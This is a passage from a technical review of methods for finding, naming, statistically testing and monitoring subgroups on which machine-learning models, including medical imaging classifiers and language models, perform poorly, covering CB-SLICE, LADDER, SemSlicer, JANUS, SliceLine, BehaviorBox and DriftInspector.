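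A profile is more consistent than the differing opinions of three students, but it has the weakness that Johnson and colleagues describe. It lists the attributes that are common in a group without testing whether the model does badly on everyone who has them.

### Names from concepts and text

Another approach builds the names into the method. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) use a concept bottleneck model. This is a network that first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE takes the examples the model got wrong, finds the concepts that most affect the final prediction, and clusters the examples by the model's scores for those concepts. To explain a cluster, it changes one predicted concept at a time and picks out the concepts that most affect whether an example belongs to it.

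On four image datasets with known weak groups, CB-SLICE's precision at 10 ranged from 0.78 to 1.00, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino on the same kind of model. The comparison favours CB-SLICE because its concept lists included the attributes that define the weak groups, such as a water background. A real failure might involve an attribute that is not on the list.

The explanations can still be more informative than a caption. In one cluster, the model had mistaken land birds for water birds, and CB-SLICE attributed the errors to a wrong prediction of "medium size", a label that belongs to water birds about 94% of the time. The water in the background, which a viewer might have blamed, was a less likely cause because the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds photographed on water. This kind of failure calls for better recognition of the concept. In other clusters, the model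 had predicted all the listed concepts correctly and still chosen the wrong class, typically because the combination was rare in training, so more examples of that combination are needed.

CB-SLICE needs complete concept labels and works only on concept bottleneck models. A developer with an ordinary network would have to train a second model, whose mistakes may differ from the original network's. Because the method clusters only mistakes, the developer still has to measure accuracy on all the examples that fit the explanation.

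CAPRA, the method in *Beyond Metadata*, bases its subgroups on named attributes, such as age band or image quality. When these attributes are missing, it predicts them from the image and uses a small set of images with recorded metadata to correct the predicted probabilities. The evaluator can then compare performance across the predicted attributes. The groups agreed with the recorded attribute most closely tied to failure for 83.3% of retinal photographs and 81.7% of skin images, compared with 37.6% and 29.1% for direct clustering of the images. On chest X-rays, CAPRA's agreement was 70.5%, slightly below direct clustering (72.2%) and well below ExMap (84.2%), which clusters maps of the image regions a model relies on.

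On the retinal photographs, most of the benefit came from raising the share of images with recorded metadata from 2% to 5%, so a hospital might not need to annotate many images. But CAPRA can only fill in attributes that somebody has already thought of, so it is closer to a way of fixing traditional subgroup analysis than to a search for hidden groups.

People can name a discovered subgroup using words from radiology reports, without listing possible names in advance. Liu and colleagues compared the words in the reports of a discovered error group with those in the reports of correctly classified images from the same class. When they had planted a fault involving medical devices, words such as "tube" and "line" stood out. When the fault involved frontal views, "portable" stood out, but a reader would have to know that portable X-rays are normally frontal to make sense of it.

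Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, gave this job to a language model. Their method works in four steps:

1. It calculates the average difference between the network's internal features for correctly classified and misclassified images of one class.
2. It retrieves the sentences from captions or radiology reports that lie closest to that difference.
3. A language model reads the sentences and proposes attributes that the network may rely on.
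4. The method divides the images by their similarity to a description of each attribute and compares accuracy on the two sides.

For pneumothorax, the language model generated a description of chest tubes. The network's accuracy was about 98% for patients whose images matched the description and 31% for those whose images did not. This agrees with the chest-drain problem that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found by hand, but the size of the gap is doubtful. The method uses the network's own features to determine whether a tube is present, and the description comes from sentences chosen to separate the network's successes from its failures. The images are therefore partly sorted by whether the network was right. In a separate comparison of ways to correct the network, Ghosh and colleagues report that it was 60.3% accurate on pneumothorax patients without a tube, so the 31% is probably too low.

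LADDER also depends on good text. For everyday photographs, descriptions written by an image-reading model worked about as well as captions, but for chest X-rays, real radiology reports gave better results.

### Testing a name on every example that fits

Once a group has a name, the evaluator can look for every example that fits it, including the ones the model got right. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, call this semantic slicing. Their tool, SemSlicer, turns a phrase such as "Muslim" into a yes-or-no question and has a language model answer it for every text in a dataset. This can find comments that a keyword search would miss, such as one that mentions only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. The evaluator then compares the tested model's accuracy on the selected texts with its overall accuracy.

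Yang and colleagues tried SemSlicer on four text datasets with 26 known groups. The tested models did significantly worse than average on seven of these groups. SemSlicer identified all seven and raised one false alarm. Labelling 6,000 comments for one group cost about $1.70 with the most accurate automatic setting, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

Mistakes in the labelling can still make a gap in accuracy look smaller. In a dataset of online comments, a model that detects toxic language was 82.8% accurate on comments that human annotators had marked as mentioning gay people, against 93.5% overall. On the comments that SemSlicer selected for this group, accuracy was 87.8%, so the gap appeared about half as large. Some of the difference may come from errors in the human labels. The researchers examined 40 comments, from four groups in this dataset, that SemSlicer had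 selected but the annotators had not marked, and judged that 24 belonged in their groups.

Checking a subgroup's name can also show that it doesn't describe what the user is looking for. One researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and received many that merely contained "he" or "she". The researcher realised they were really interested in power imbalances, and searching for those produced a more useful group.

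Yang and colleagues tested only text. A model that answers questions about images could do the same for photographs, but someone would first have to measure how often it mislabels them. Some descriptions also have no clear boundary, such as stop signs "far away from the camera", an example from Johnson and colleagues. For tasks such as finding objects in images, *GH-ESD* (2025) scores how well each object fits a description instead of giving a yes or no. It includes both correct and incorrect predictions, and counts the description as a systematic weakness only if error rises consistently as the fit improves.

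### Responding to a weak group

The fastest response is deferral to a specialist. Bissoto and colleagues suggest three further responses, depending on what the group has in common.

If the shared factor is clinically relevant to the disease, such as age or weight, they suggest recalibrating the model for that group. A common way is to fit two numbers, *a* and *b*, on labelled members of the group and replace each predicted probability p with a new one, p′:

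log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

Recalibration keeps the patients in the same order as long as *b* is positive, so it can correct scores that are too high or too low, but it cannot help the model tell sick and healthy members apart. It would suit A10, where the ranking is already sound, more than the group of older patients found with BiomedCLIP, where the model's AUROC is only 0.79.

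If the problem lies in how the image was taken, a hospital can take another. A front-to-back X-ray magnifies the heart, so doctors prefer a back-to-front view when they look for enlargement. The model's sensitivity was 0.59 on back-to-front images and 0.46 on front-to-back ones. Repeating the X-ray back-to-front would not necessarily raise sensitivity by 13 points, because the two sets of images come largely from different patients, and those who can stand for a back-to-front view are often less ill. Some patients could not have a back-to-front view at all.

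The third case is a misleading feature, such as a pacemaker that the model treats as a sign of disease. Bissoto and colleagues suggest retraining in this case, and they tried it on A10. They marked each image as inside or outside the group, then retrained the model with groupDRO, a method that minimises the error on whichever group is doing worst. GroupDRO reweights the existing data, whereas adding patients from a weak group, as in the hospital study, requires new data.

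The researchers used only the A10 marks for training and tuning and kept a set of real pacemaker labels for the final test, which made the test fair. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on pacemaker cases.

But the pacemaker labels cover only 200 test images, and the paper gives no confidence interval. If 30 of the 200 patients had an enlarged heart, about the same share as in the whole test set, detecting just two more of them would raise balanced accuracy by 3.3 points. The margin of error around a balanced accuracy of 70% would be about plus or minus 9 points, and still about 6 if half the patients had an enlarged heart. Both models read the same images, so a paired comparison would be somewhat more precise, but a gain this small could easily be chance.

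A larger test should also include a control. Images in A10 have high scores, and giving more weight to high-scoring images might reduce false alarms whether or not they show pacemakers. The researchers could repeat the retraining with the same number of images, chosen at random from those with similar scores. If that reduced false alarms equally well, the improvement would not depend on having discovered A10.

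### Groups without a name

Deferral and retraining with a group's labels do not require a name for the group. Bissoto and colleagues suggest other uses for an unexplained group such as A6. A hospital can track the model's results on it, and a developer can use it as a hard test for the next version.

Other responses require a name for the subgroup. Without one, nobody can request more patients of the same kind or decide whether another X-ray would help. A doctor who receives a warning without a reason has little basis for judging whether it applies to the patient.

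An unnamed group should at least help a hospital find more missed patients per reading than a simpler rule would. Suppose that a model performs poorly on a group of 1,000 patients, detecting only 10 of the 100 who are sick. If a specialist who read all 1,000 images would detect 85, the hospital would find 75 more patients, or about one for every 13 readings. The specialist could instead read the images of 1,000 patients whose scores fall just below the threshold, which requires no clustering. Comparing the two approaches requires new labelled cases but no description of the group. If the group does better, the hospital has a reason to use it.

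## Language-model tests: separating real error patterns from chance

A search through enough groups will turn up large performance gaps even if the model works equally well on all of them. In the hospital study, Slice Finder searched 34,716 candidate groups. If none of them had truly differed from the other patients, testing each one at the usual 5% level would still have flagged about 1,736. Some datasets have far more candidates. In *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, Giobergia, de Alfaro and colleagues (2024) counted 192,099 groups that each covered at least 1% of a census dataset of 48,842 people, or almost four groups per person.

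Selection also exaggerates real gaps, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose a model's error rate is 10 points higher in one group, and the estimate has a standard error of 5 points. If evaluators report the gap only when it is statistically significant, the gaps they report will average about 14 points.

The remedies are well established, but they need data. In a recent audit of a language model, small samples were enough to confirm a very large error pattern but would usually have missed gaps of 15 points or less.

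### Handling many comparisons

The simplest remedy is to split the data into a discovery set and a holdout set. The holdout estimates are free of the winner's curse because the holdout data were not used to choose the groups. Choosing which groups to test after seeing their holdout results would bring the bias back. *meval* (2025), a paper on a toolbox for subgroup analysis, calls this "hypothesizing after the results are known".

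Splitting the data leaves less for each step. Siegl and colleagues divided each dataset into four equal parts, for training, search, significance testing and final evaluation. Their smallest dataset had 690 records, so each part had only about 170, which helps explain why none of the groups their AUROC search found in that dataset passed the significance test.

If several groups reach the holdout set, the evaluator still has to correct for multiple tests. The Bonferroni correction, which *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) describes as the simplest in concept, limits the chance of even one false finding by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With 34,716 tests, a gap has to be about 4.8 standard errors wide to count as significant, instead of the usual 2. With 13 groups on a holdout set, it has to be 2.9 standard errors wide. A holdout set with half the data has standard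 errors 1.4 times as large, so 2.9 is equivalent to 4.1 on the full data, still below 4.8.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never yields fewer significant results. It compares the smallest of *m* p-values with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The *meval* toolbox uses this method.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Bissoto and colleagues used for their metadata profiles, instead limits the false discovery rate, the average share of findings that are false. It sorts the p-values and finds the largest rank *r* for which

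p-value at rank *r* ≤ *q* × *r* / *m*

where *q* is the share the evaluator will tolerate. It then accepts the first *r* findings. The guarantee can fail for some kinds of dependence between tests, and subgroups often share members. Siegl and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Yekutieli version, which is valid under any dependence. For 34,716 tests, its thresholds are about 11 times stricter.

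Six hypothetical groups with p-values of 0.004, 0.009, 0.02, 0.03, 0.045 and 0.30 show the difference at the 5% level:

| Method | What it limits | Groups flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | False alarms in each single test | 5 |
| Bonferroni | Chance of any false finding | 1 |
| Holm | Chance of any false finding | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Average share of findings that are false | 4 |

These methods depend on the number of tests, which may not be known in advance in an open-ended search. Chung and colleagues therefore use alpha-investing in Slice Finder. The search starts with a budget of, say, 0.05. Each test uses some of it, and each significant result adds to it. This limits the expected number of false findings divided by the expected number of all findings, which is similar to the false discovery rate. The order of the tests matters because Slice Finder risks its whole budget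 on each one, so an early failure can leave little for the rest. This approach is based on the assumption that the groups tested first are the most likely to be real.

Permutation tests estimate how large a gap chance alone can produce. The evaluator shuffles the errors among the cases, which breaks any link between errors and groups, then recalculates every gap, and repeats this thousands of times. A version called max-T records the largest gap in each shuffle and flags a gap in the original data only if it exceeds 95% of those largest gaps. When no group truly differs, this keeps the chance of any false finding at about 5%. Each shuffle applies to all groups at once, so the gaps of overlapping groups stay correlated, as they are in the original data. Max-T can therefore be less strict than Bonferroni when groups overlap heavily.

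Siegl and colleagues use a related test that compares each group with 1,000 random groups of the same size and the same mix of positive and negative cases. If none of the 1,000 performs as badly as the real group, their p-value is 0, which would remain significant after any correction for multiple testing. A common fix is to count the real group as one of the draws, which would make the smallest possible p-value about 0.001.

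### How JANUS works

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) compared several of these methods on the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. Far stronger models now exist, so the scores only illustrate the statistics. The paper also introduced JANUS, a method that checks proposed error patterns before anyone reports them.

JANUS starts from a list of descriptors, which are yes-or-no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long. The auditor fixes the rule for defining them before looking at errors in the discovery set. The method then has five steps:

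1. The auditor divides the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. For each descriptor, JANUS calculates the lift on the discovery set. This is the error rate on questions with the property minus the error rate on the others.
3. It creates decoys by picking descriptors at random and shuffling their yes and no labels among the questions. A decoy covers as many questions as the original but has no real connection to the errors.
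4. It uses the decoys to set a threshold, and keeps every descriptor whose lift is at least that large in either direction.
5. It measures those descriptors on the holdout set. It confirms one only if the lift has the same direction, is at least 10 points, and rests on enough questions.

The threshold in step 4 depends on an estimate of how many findings are false. For a possible threshold τ (tau), let R(τ) be the number of descriptors that reach it and D(τ) the number of decoys that do. With L descriptors and K decoys,

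estimated false discovery proportion = (L / K) × D(τ) / max(1, R(τ))

JANUS picks the smallest threshold that keeps this estimate at 10% or less. If 10 descriptors are compared with 200 decoys and 6 descriptors reach a threshold, the estimate stays within that limit as long as no more than 12 decoys reach it, since (10/200) × 12/6 = 0.10. The estimate does not guarantee that the actual false discovery rate is below 10%.

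### A test with a built-in weakness

Repantis and colleagues first wrote 160 questions that each asked for a renewal code from a document full of tables. For half of the questions, one table linked the project directly to its code. For the other half, the model had to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. In one recorded error, the model returned the vendor's identifier instead of the code.

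The researchers varied four other properties. Some questions were indirect and named a staff badge instead of a project, which added two lookups. Some documents contained misleading rows with similar names, some had the needed rows near the ends of the tables, and some presented the tables as running text. These five properties and five combinations of them gave ten descriptors.

The model answered 102 questions correctly. Of its 58 errors, 52 were on long lookup chains. JANUS confirmed six descriptors:

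| Descriptor | Errors with it | Errors without it | Discovery lift (points) | Holdout lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, similar names | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, similar names | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
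| Needed rows late | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

The long-chain result is solid. When the researchers divided the same answers in 200 other ways, JANUS confirmed the result every time. It confirmed the effect of late rows in 144 of those divisions and the three-part combination in 132.

But the table contains fewer than six separate weaknesses, as Repantis and colleagues acknowledge. Long chains with similar names had an error rate of 62.5%, slightly below the 65% for all long chains, so the similar names added no difficulty. The error rate was lower still for long chains in running text. Both combinations stand out only because they contain long chains. Siegl and colleagues score narrow groups by comparing them with the broader groups around them, which would remove both combinations.

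### A search with SliceLine

The researchers also ran SliceLine, a search method published by Sagadeeva and Boehm in 2021. According to *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), SliceLine, like Slice Finder, starts with groups that share one attribute and adds further attributes one at a time, up to a chosen limit. At each stage, it discards groups below a minimum size, scores the rest by their errors and size, and updates a list of the worst groups. A setting controls the balance between errors and size in the score. When a group fails certain conditions, SliceLine can skip all the smaller groups within it, because they would fail too.

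Among the 160 questions, SliceLine found a group with an 88% error rate, in which the chain was long and the needed rows were not late. The published figures imply a rate of about 43% for long chains with late rows. This difference is probably real, since each group has 40 questions. JANUS could not have reported the group because it tests only the patterns that someone proposes, and this combination was not among the ten descriptors.

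SliceLine also returned groups from two public benchmarks, where nobody knew the true error patterns. MuSiQue's questions require facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2 has multiple-choice questions about long texts. The researchers used 150 questions from MuSiQue and the 115 from LongBench v2 that met their limits on format and length. The model's overall error rate was 44% on MuSiQue and 51% on LongBench v2. SliceLine listed groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2. JANUS tested seven descriptors on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench v2, and confirmed none of them.

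A small group can reach an error rate of 93% by chance, for example with 14 errors in 15 questions. If the 59 errors on LongBench v2 were scattered at random, about one in 3,000 groups of 15 would have at least 14 errors. Combining 41 yes-or-no properties three at a time gives 85,280 groups, with an average of 14 questions each. A search could therefore find several groups with this many errors by chance, even if only some of the 85,280 have as many as 15 questions.

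A separate analysis of LongBench v2 shows how an apparent pattern can weaken under further testing. Of 34 descriptors, 20 had a lift of at least 10 points on the discovery set, but only one passed an uncorrected significance test. That descriptor was a high density of named entities, and texts with it had an error rate 36 points lower (p = 0.008). After correction for 34 tests, the p-value was 0.28. On the holdout set, the difference was 5 points.

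### False reports and missed patterns

JANUS performed no better than standard methods. On the 160 questions, Benjamini–Hochberg with *q* set to 10% selected the same six descriptors as JANUS. Max-T selected three, and Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% selected two. All of these descriptors passed the same holdout check. No method selected any descriptors on the public benchmarks.

To measure false alarms, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors within each part of the data 50,000 times for each audit, so that any pattern had to be false. They counted how often each method confirmed at least one pattern.

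| Audit | JANUS | Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 160 table questions | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 8.5% | 1.4% |

The 8.5% false-report rate comes largely from using too few decoys. With 41 descriptors and 100 decoys, a lone descriptor passes the discovery stage only if no decoy matches its lift. When there are no real error patterns, all the lifts are noise, so if the 141 lifts were independent, the largest would belong to a descriptor about 29% of the time. In the simulation, at least one descriptor passed the discovery stage in only 23% of runs, probably because many descriptors overlap. In a similar simulation with 1,000 decoys, this fell to 10%, and the false-report rate fell to 3.7%. Decoys take little computation, so an auditor has little reason to stop at 100.

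The holdout check removed between 63% and 76% of the false patterns, judging by the share of runs that still had one afterwards. A significance test on the holdout data would have removed more, because chance alone often produces a 10-point difference when each side of a comparison has only 30 questions.

Missed patterns are a bigger problem. The researchers simulated audits of the same sizes in which one descriptor truly raised the error rate above a 40% baseline, and counted how often JANUS confirmed the effect.

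| True gap | 160 table questions | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 10 points | 3.3% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| 15 points | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% |
| Gap confirmed about 80% of the time | 36–37 points | 36–37 points | 46–47 points |

A small audit that finds no weak subgroups is therefore not reassuring. In the chest X-ray study, the model's sensitivity for Black patients differed from the average by 13 points. An audit the size of the LongBench v2 audit would probably miss an error gap that large more than nine times in ten. A report of "no weak subgroups found" needs to include the smallest gap the search could have detected.

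### How many cases a check needs

For the JANUS holdout check, the paper gives a formula for the number of questions that would let a real gap pass 80% of the time:

n ≈ (0.84 / (δ − c))² × [p₁(1 − p₁)/π + p₀(1 − p₀)/(1 − π)]

Here δ is the true gap, c is the minimum gap the rule requires, p₁ and p₀ are the error rates inside and outside the group, and π is the group's share of the questions. If the error rates are 55% and 40% and the minimum gap is 10 points, the holdout set needs about 275 questions when the group makes up half of them, and about 775 when it makes up a tenth. These counts exclude the discovery set. A true gap of exactly 10 points would pass only about half the time, however much data the auditor collected.

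In medicine, the number of patients with the disease usually sets the limit. The number needed to estimate a sensitivity *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For the X-ray model's sensitivity of 0.47 and a margin of 0.10, this gives 96 patients with the disease. At 15% prevalence, finding them takes about 640 images. The table shows that detecting a difference takes more. Its last two rows assume that the evaluator already knows the overall sensitivity precisely and wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

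| Aim | Positive cases in the group | Images in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a sensitivity of 0.47 to within 0.10 | 96 | 640 |
| Estimate it to within 0.05 | 383 | 2,550 |
| Detect a drop to 0.37 in one group named in advance | 192 | 1,280 |
| Detect the same drop when testing 15 groups, with Bonferroni | 350 | 2,330 |

These counts include only images from the group. If the group makes up 5% of patients, the first row requires 12,800 images in total and the last requires about 46,600, more than twice the size of the X-ray study's test set.

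### Correcting an estimate after selection

When the data are too scarce to split, an evaluator can try to estimate the winner's curse and subtract it. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, do this for clinical trials, where researchers search for patients whom a treatment harms. For each candidate group, the search estimates a hazard ratio, which is the rate of events such as tumour recurrence among treated patients divided by the rate among controls. A ratio above 1 suggests harm, and the search reports the group with the highest ratio.

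The correction keeps the list of candidate groups fixed. Two measurements with four cut-offs each, for example, give up to 136 groups. The computer then gives the patients random weights, which shifts the estimates for all the groups at once, and picks a new winner. It repeats this thousands of times. Winners tend to be groups that the weights have pushed upwards, and the average push is an estimate of the selection bias. On a logarithmic scale,

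corrected effect = original effect − average shift of each round's winner − average shift of the original group

The last term averages about zero, but the researchers need it to calculate the confidence interval.

León and Anderson tested the correction on simulated trials in which the treatment had no effect in one subgroup and helped everyone else. Three search methods overstated the subgroup's hazard ratio by 57% to 63% before the correction, which brought the average error to between −10% and +7%. In another simulation, the treatment helped the subgroup, with a true hazard ratio of 0.75, but uncorrected estimates from trials with 500 patients averaged 1.59. The correction reduced the overstatement from 111% to about 18%.

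The correction makes the estimate more accurate, but it does not show whether the finding is real. In the simulation where the treatment harmed nobody, the three methods still identified a harmful subgroup in 66%, 70% and 98% of trials. León and Anderson recommend estimating this false-positive rate by simulation and reporting it next to the corrected effect.

The same idea could be useful for model evaluation, but the theory requires a fixed list of groups and a search that ranks them by the same number it reports. An exhaustive search that ranks groups defined by recorded attributes by their error rate would meet both conditions. Image clustering fails the first because new data produce new clusters, and AFISP fails the second because it selects patients by loss and then reports AUROC.

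### Comparing two language models

Subgroup discovery can also look for text that one language model predicts better than another. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) did this with about 80 million words from web pages, books, code and other sources. They represented each word in its context by an embedding of 768 numbers plus the probability that each of the two models gave the word. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each input as a combination of a few features, then learned 3,000 features from these representations. For each feature, they took up to 50 of the words that activated it most, and kept the feature if the two models' probabilities for those words differed enough. Another language model named the features, and the researchers corrected or discarded names that did not fit.

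The usual overall measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Llama 2 and OLMo 2, two families of open models, had almost the same perplexity at equal size (9.86 and 9.80 for the smaller versions), but comparisons between the families produced the most features. OLMo models were better at some separators and HTML, and Llama models were better at quotation marks and tabs. The chat version of the smaller Llama model had much worse perplexity than the base version, 13.9 against 9.9, but did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated them.

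BehaviorBox shares a weakness with the X-ray clustering. Tjuatja and Neubig gave the two probabilities 70% of the weight in the input, then measured the difference on the same words that had defined the features. Part of each difference therefore comes from how the features were selected.

Testing the predictions on new text avoids this problem. The researchers chose eight strings, such as tabs and commas, from the features and predicted which of the two larger models would write each one more often. They then had each model generate text freely and compared 500 samples from each. Six of the eight predictions were significant at the 5% level before correcting for multiple tests. By the published p-values, all six remain significant at that level after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but only three do after a Holm correction. This is good evidence that at least some of the differences are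 real, although how often a model writes tabs or commas matters little to most users.

Developers could use this kind of comparison before replacing a model with a new version. For models whose answers are either right or wrong, Chung and colleagues suggest the more direct method of subtracting the old model's loss from the new model's on every case, then searching for groups where the difference is large. An update that improves the average could still make the model worse for some groups, and the search for those groups needs the same protection against chance.

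## Tracking known subgroups as new data arrive

A model can become worse for one group even if nobody changes it, because the people it serves or the conditions around it change. Giobergia and colleagues describe a model that predicts income from census data and is almost always right about women under 36 who work in the private sector. If these women's pay rises, the model keeps predicting their old incomes. They make up about 10% of the population, so overall accuracy barely changes.

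Giobergia and colleagues' DriftInspector method lists subgroups before a model's release and checks each one for a change as new data arrive. In tests with planted changes, it usually missed fewer of them than methods that watch only overall performance. But it needs a steady supply of correct labels, which hospitals often get late or not at all. Other methods need fewer labels or none, but they detect less.

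### From a list of groups to an alarm

DriftInspector works in four steps:

1. Before release, an algorithm lists every combination of attribute values that covers at least a chosen share of the training data, such as 1%. A combination can't be more common than any of its parts, so the algorithm can skip everything narrower than a combination that is already too rare.
2. The developer picks a reference window, a set of labelled cases from a period when the model worked as expected, and DriftInspector calculates performance in every group on the list.
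3. It repeats the calculation for the current window, which holds the latest labelled cases.
4. It compares the two windows group by group and raises an alarm if the change in any group exceeds a threshold.

The census data have 14 attributes and produce the 192,099 groups mentioned earlier. To sort cases into so many groups quickly, DriftInspector gives each attribute in a three-attribute group a weight of one third. A case with all three attributes scores 1. A case with only two of them scores 0.67, which the method rounds down to 0. One matrix multiplication computes the scores for all cases and groups at once. In timing tests, DriftInspector was about 100 times faster than the fastest standard detector run separately on each group.

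The drift in a group is the difference in performance between the windows:

Δ = h(reference) − h(current)

Here h is a share of cases, such as the share of predictions that are correct. It could also be sensitivity or the false positive rate (the share of actual negatives that the model flags). It can't be AUROC, which compares pairs of cases.

A small group's performance fluctuates by chance, so DriftInspector divides the change by its uncertainty. If a window contains *a* correct and *b* incorrect predictions for the group, the estimated accuracy μ and its variance ν are

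μ = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

ν = (a + 1)(b + 1) / [(a + b + 2)² (a + b + 3)]

and the test statistic is

t = |μ(reference) − μ(current)| / √(ν(reference) + ν(current))

The added ones and twos come from assuming, before seeing any data, that every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely. They keep the estimated accuracy of a tiny group from looking certain. For example, five correct predictions out of five give an estimate of 0.86, with a variance above zero.

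Suppose the model is right about 190 of a group's 200 members in the reference window and 48 of 60 in the current one.

| Window | Correct | μ | ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 190 of 200 | 0.946 | 0.00025 |
| Current | 48 of 60 | 0.790 | 0.00263 |

The statistic is 0.155 / 0.054, or about 2.9. Accuracy in the group has fallen by 15 points, but if the group makes up 5% of the data and nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by only 0.75 points.

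This would not trigger an alarm, because Giobergia and colleagues set the threshold at 5. With 60 cases in the current window, accuracy would have to drop to 63% to trigger one. To detect a fall to 80%, the window would need about 260 members of the group, which means about 5,200 labelled cases overall.

An alarm also doesn't always mean that the model has become worse. The statistic doesn't reflect the direction of the change, so an improvement can trigger an alarm. A change in prevalence can trigger one too, unless the hospital tracks sensitivity and specificity instead of accuracy.

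### Tests with planted changes

Giobergia and colleagues tested DriftInspector on the census data, known as Adult, and on CelebA, a set of 205,599 photographs of faces with 26,597 groups. In each run, they trained a model on half of the data and divided the rest into 30 batches. Each window held five batches. Half of the runs had no planted change. In the other half, they left the first ten batches alone, introduced a change in one randomly chosen group over the next ten, and kept it constant in the last ten. They flipped labels in the group on Adult and blurred its photographs on CelebA.

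DriftInspector was compared with seven standard detectors that monitored only overall performance. DDM, for example, raises an alarm when the error rate climbs well above its lowest level so far.

| Method | Adult: false alarms | Adult: missed changes | CelebA: false alarms | CelebA: missed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriftInspector | 1.6% | 14.6% | 0% | 1.8% |
| DDM | 1.8% | 25.3% | 6.7% | 12.1% |
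| Page-Hinkley | 1.8% | 26.0% | 56.6% | 1.5% |
| Fisher's exact test | 10.0% | 34.8% | 17.6% | 16.8% |
| Chi-squared test | 7.4% | 37.7% | 17.8% | 19.8% |
| KSWIN | 41.5% | 39.4% | 86.1% | 1.7% |
| ADWIN | 0% | 45.4% | 0% | 24.3% |
| HDDM | 2.4% | 45.6% | 8.3% | 20.8% |

On CelebA, two baselines missed slightly fewer changes than DriftInspector, but they raised false alarms in more than half of the unchanged runs.

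DriftInspector's advantage over monitoring overall performance came from small groups, and it nearly disappeared when the changed group made up 10% or more of the data. But DriftInspector is probably weak at detecting changes in the smallest groups. A window of five Adult batches holds about 4,070 people, so a group at the 1% minimum has about 41 members. If the model classified 39 of them correctly in the reference window, DriftInspector would raise an alarm only if that number fell to 20 in the current window.

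The experiments show that looking inside subgroups helps, but not that this statistic is the best one to use there. Running the seven baselines on every subgroup would have taken too long, so the researchers only timed them.

DriftInspector was also tested on four artificial datasets in which the change affected all the data. It classified every run correctly on two of them and 89% on a third, where the best baseline reached 93%. On the fourth, a simulated digital display with noisy segments, it classified half the runs correctly, which is no better than guessing, and no baseline exceeded 51%.

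An alarm comes with a ranked list of groups that someone has to sort through. In one CelebA run, the researchers blurred photographs of young people with big lips, wavy hair and lipstick, which made up 7.5% of the test data. Accuracy in this group fell by 62 points, but the group ranked only 17th because many narrower versions of it had changed more. After the researchers removed narrower groups whose statistics were within 5 of a broader group's, the original group ranked second.

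Real changes may be harder to spot than a 62-point fall. The best evidence from unaltered data comes from 33,716 emails sent between 1999 and 2005, many of them from Enron. Giobergia and colleagues trained a spam filter on the oldest third and ran it on the rest. The overall false positive rate did not rise, but for emails containing "date" or "schedule" it went from about 0 to over 80%. Enron had started sending automated internal messages with those words, and the filter marked them as spam.

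### Long lists and repeated checks

A change in any one group is enough to trigger an alarm, so false alarms become more likely as more groups are tracked. The table gives the chance of at least one false alarm when no group has changed, assuming that the groups are independent and the statistic is normally distributed.

| Groups on the list | Threshold of 2 | Threshold of 3 | Threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
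| 1 | 5% | 0.3% | Under 0.001% |
| 20 | 61% | 5% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 93% | 0.06% |
| 192,099 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 10% |

A threshold of 5 is close to the 5.15 that a Bonferroni correction would require for 192,099 groups. The measured false-alarm rate on Adult was 1.6% instead of 10%, probably because the groups overlap so much.

In practice, a larger share of the alarms would be false than these rates suggest, because real changes would be rarer than in the experiments. If only one check in 50 coincided with a real change, nearly half of the alarms would be false at the Adult rates. The researchers found that a value of 5 worked best on Adult for groups below 10% of the data, but half of their runs contained a change, and they gave misses and false alarms equal weight.

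Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 1.6% false-alarm rate, twelve independent monthly checks have an 18% chance of at least one. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) therefore proposes dividing a measure of error, such as the expected number of false detections, by the expected monitoring time. A hospital could then limit this error per year of use instead of per check.

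A shorter list of groups would allow a lower threshold. DriftInspector can monitor any groups whose members it can identify, so a hospital could give it AFISP's 13 rules. A Bonferroni correction for 13 groups requires a threshold of about 2.9, which would make the fall in the worked example borderline. But a list of groups on which the model performs poorly would omit those on which it used to perform well, such as the young women in the census example. Adding the main named groups would cover some of these.

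A fixed list of subgroups can also miss cases that were rare or absent in the training data. The researchers could see the spam filter's problem only because "schedule" was already a common word when they drew up the list. SHIFT, the method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), instead searches for affected subgroups after a change.

### Waiting and paying for labels

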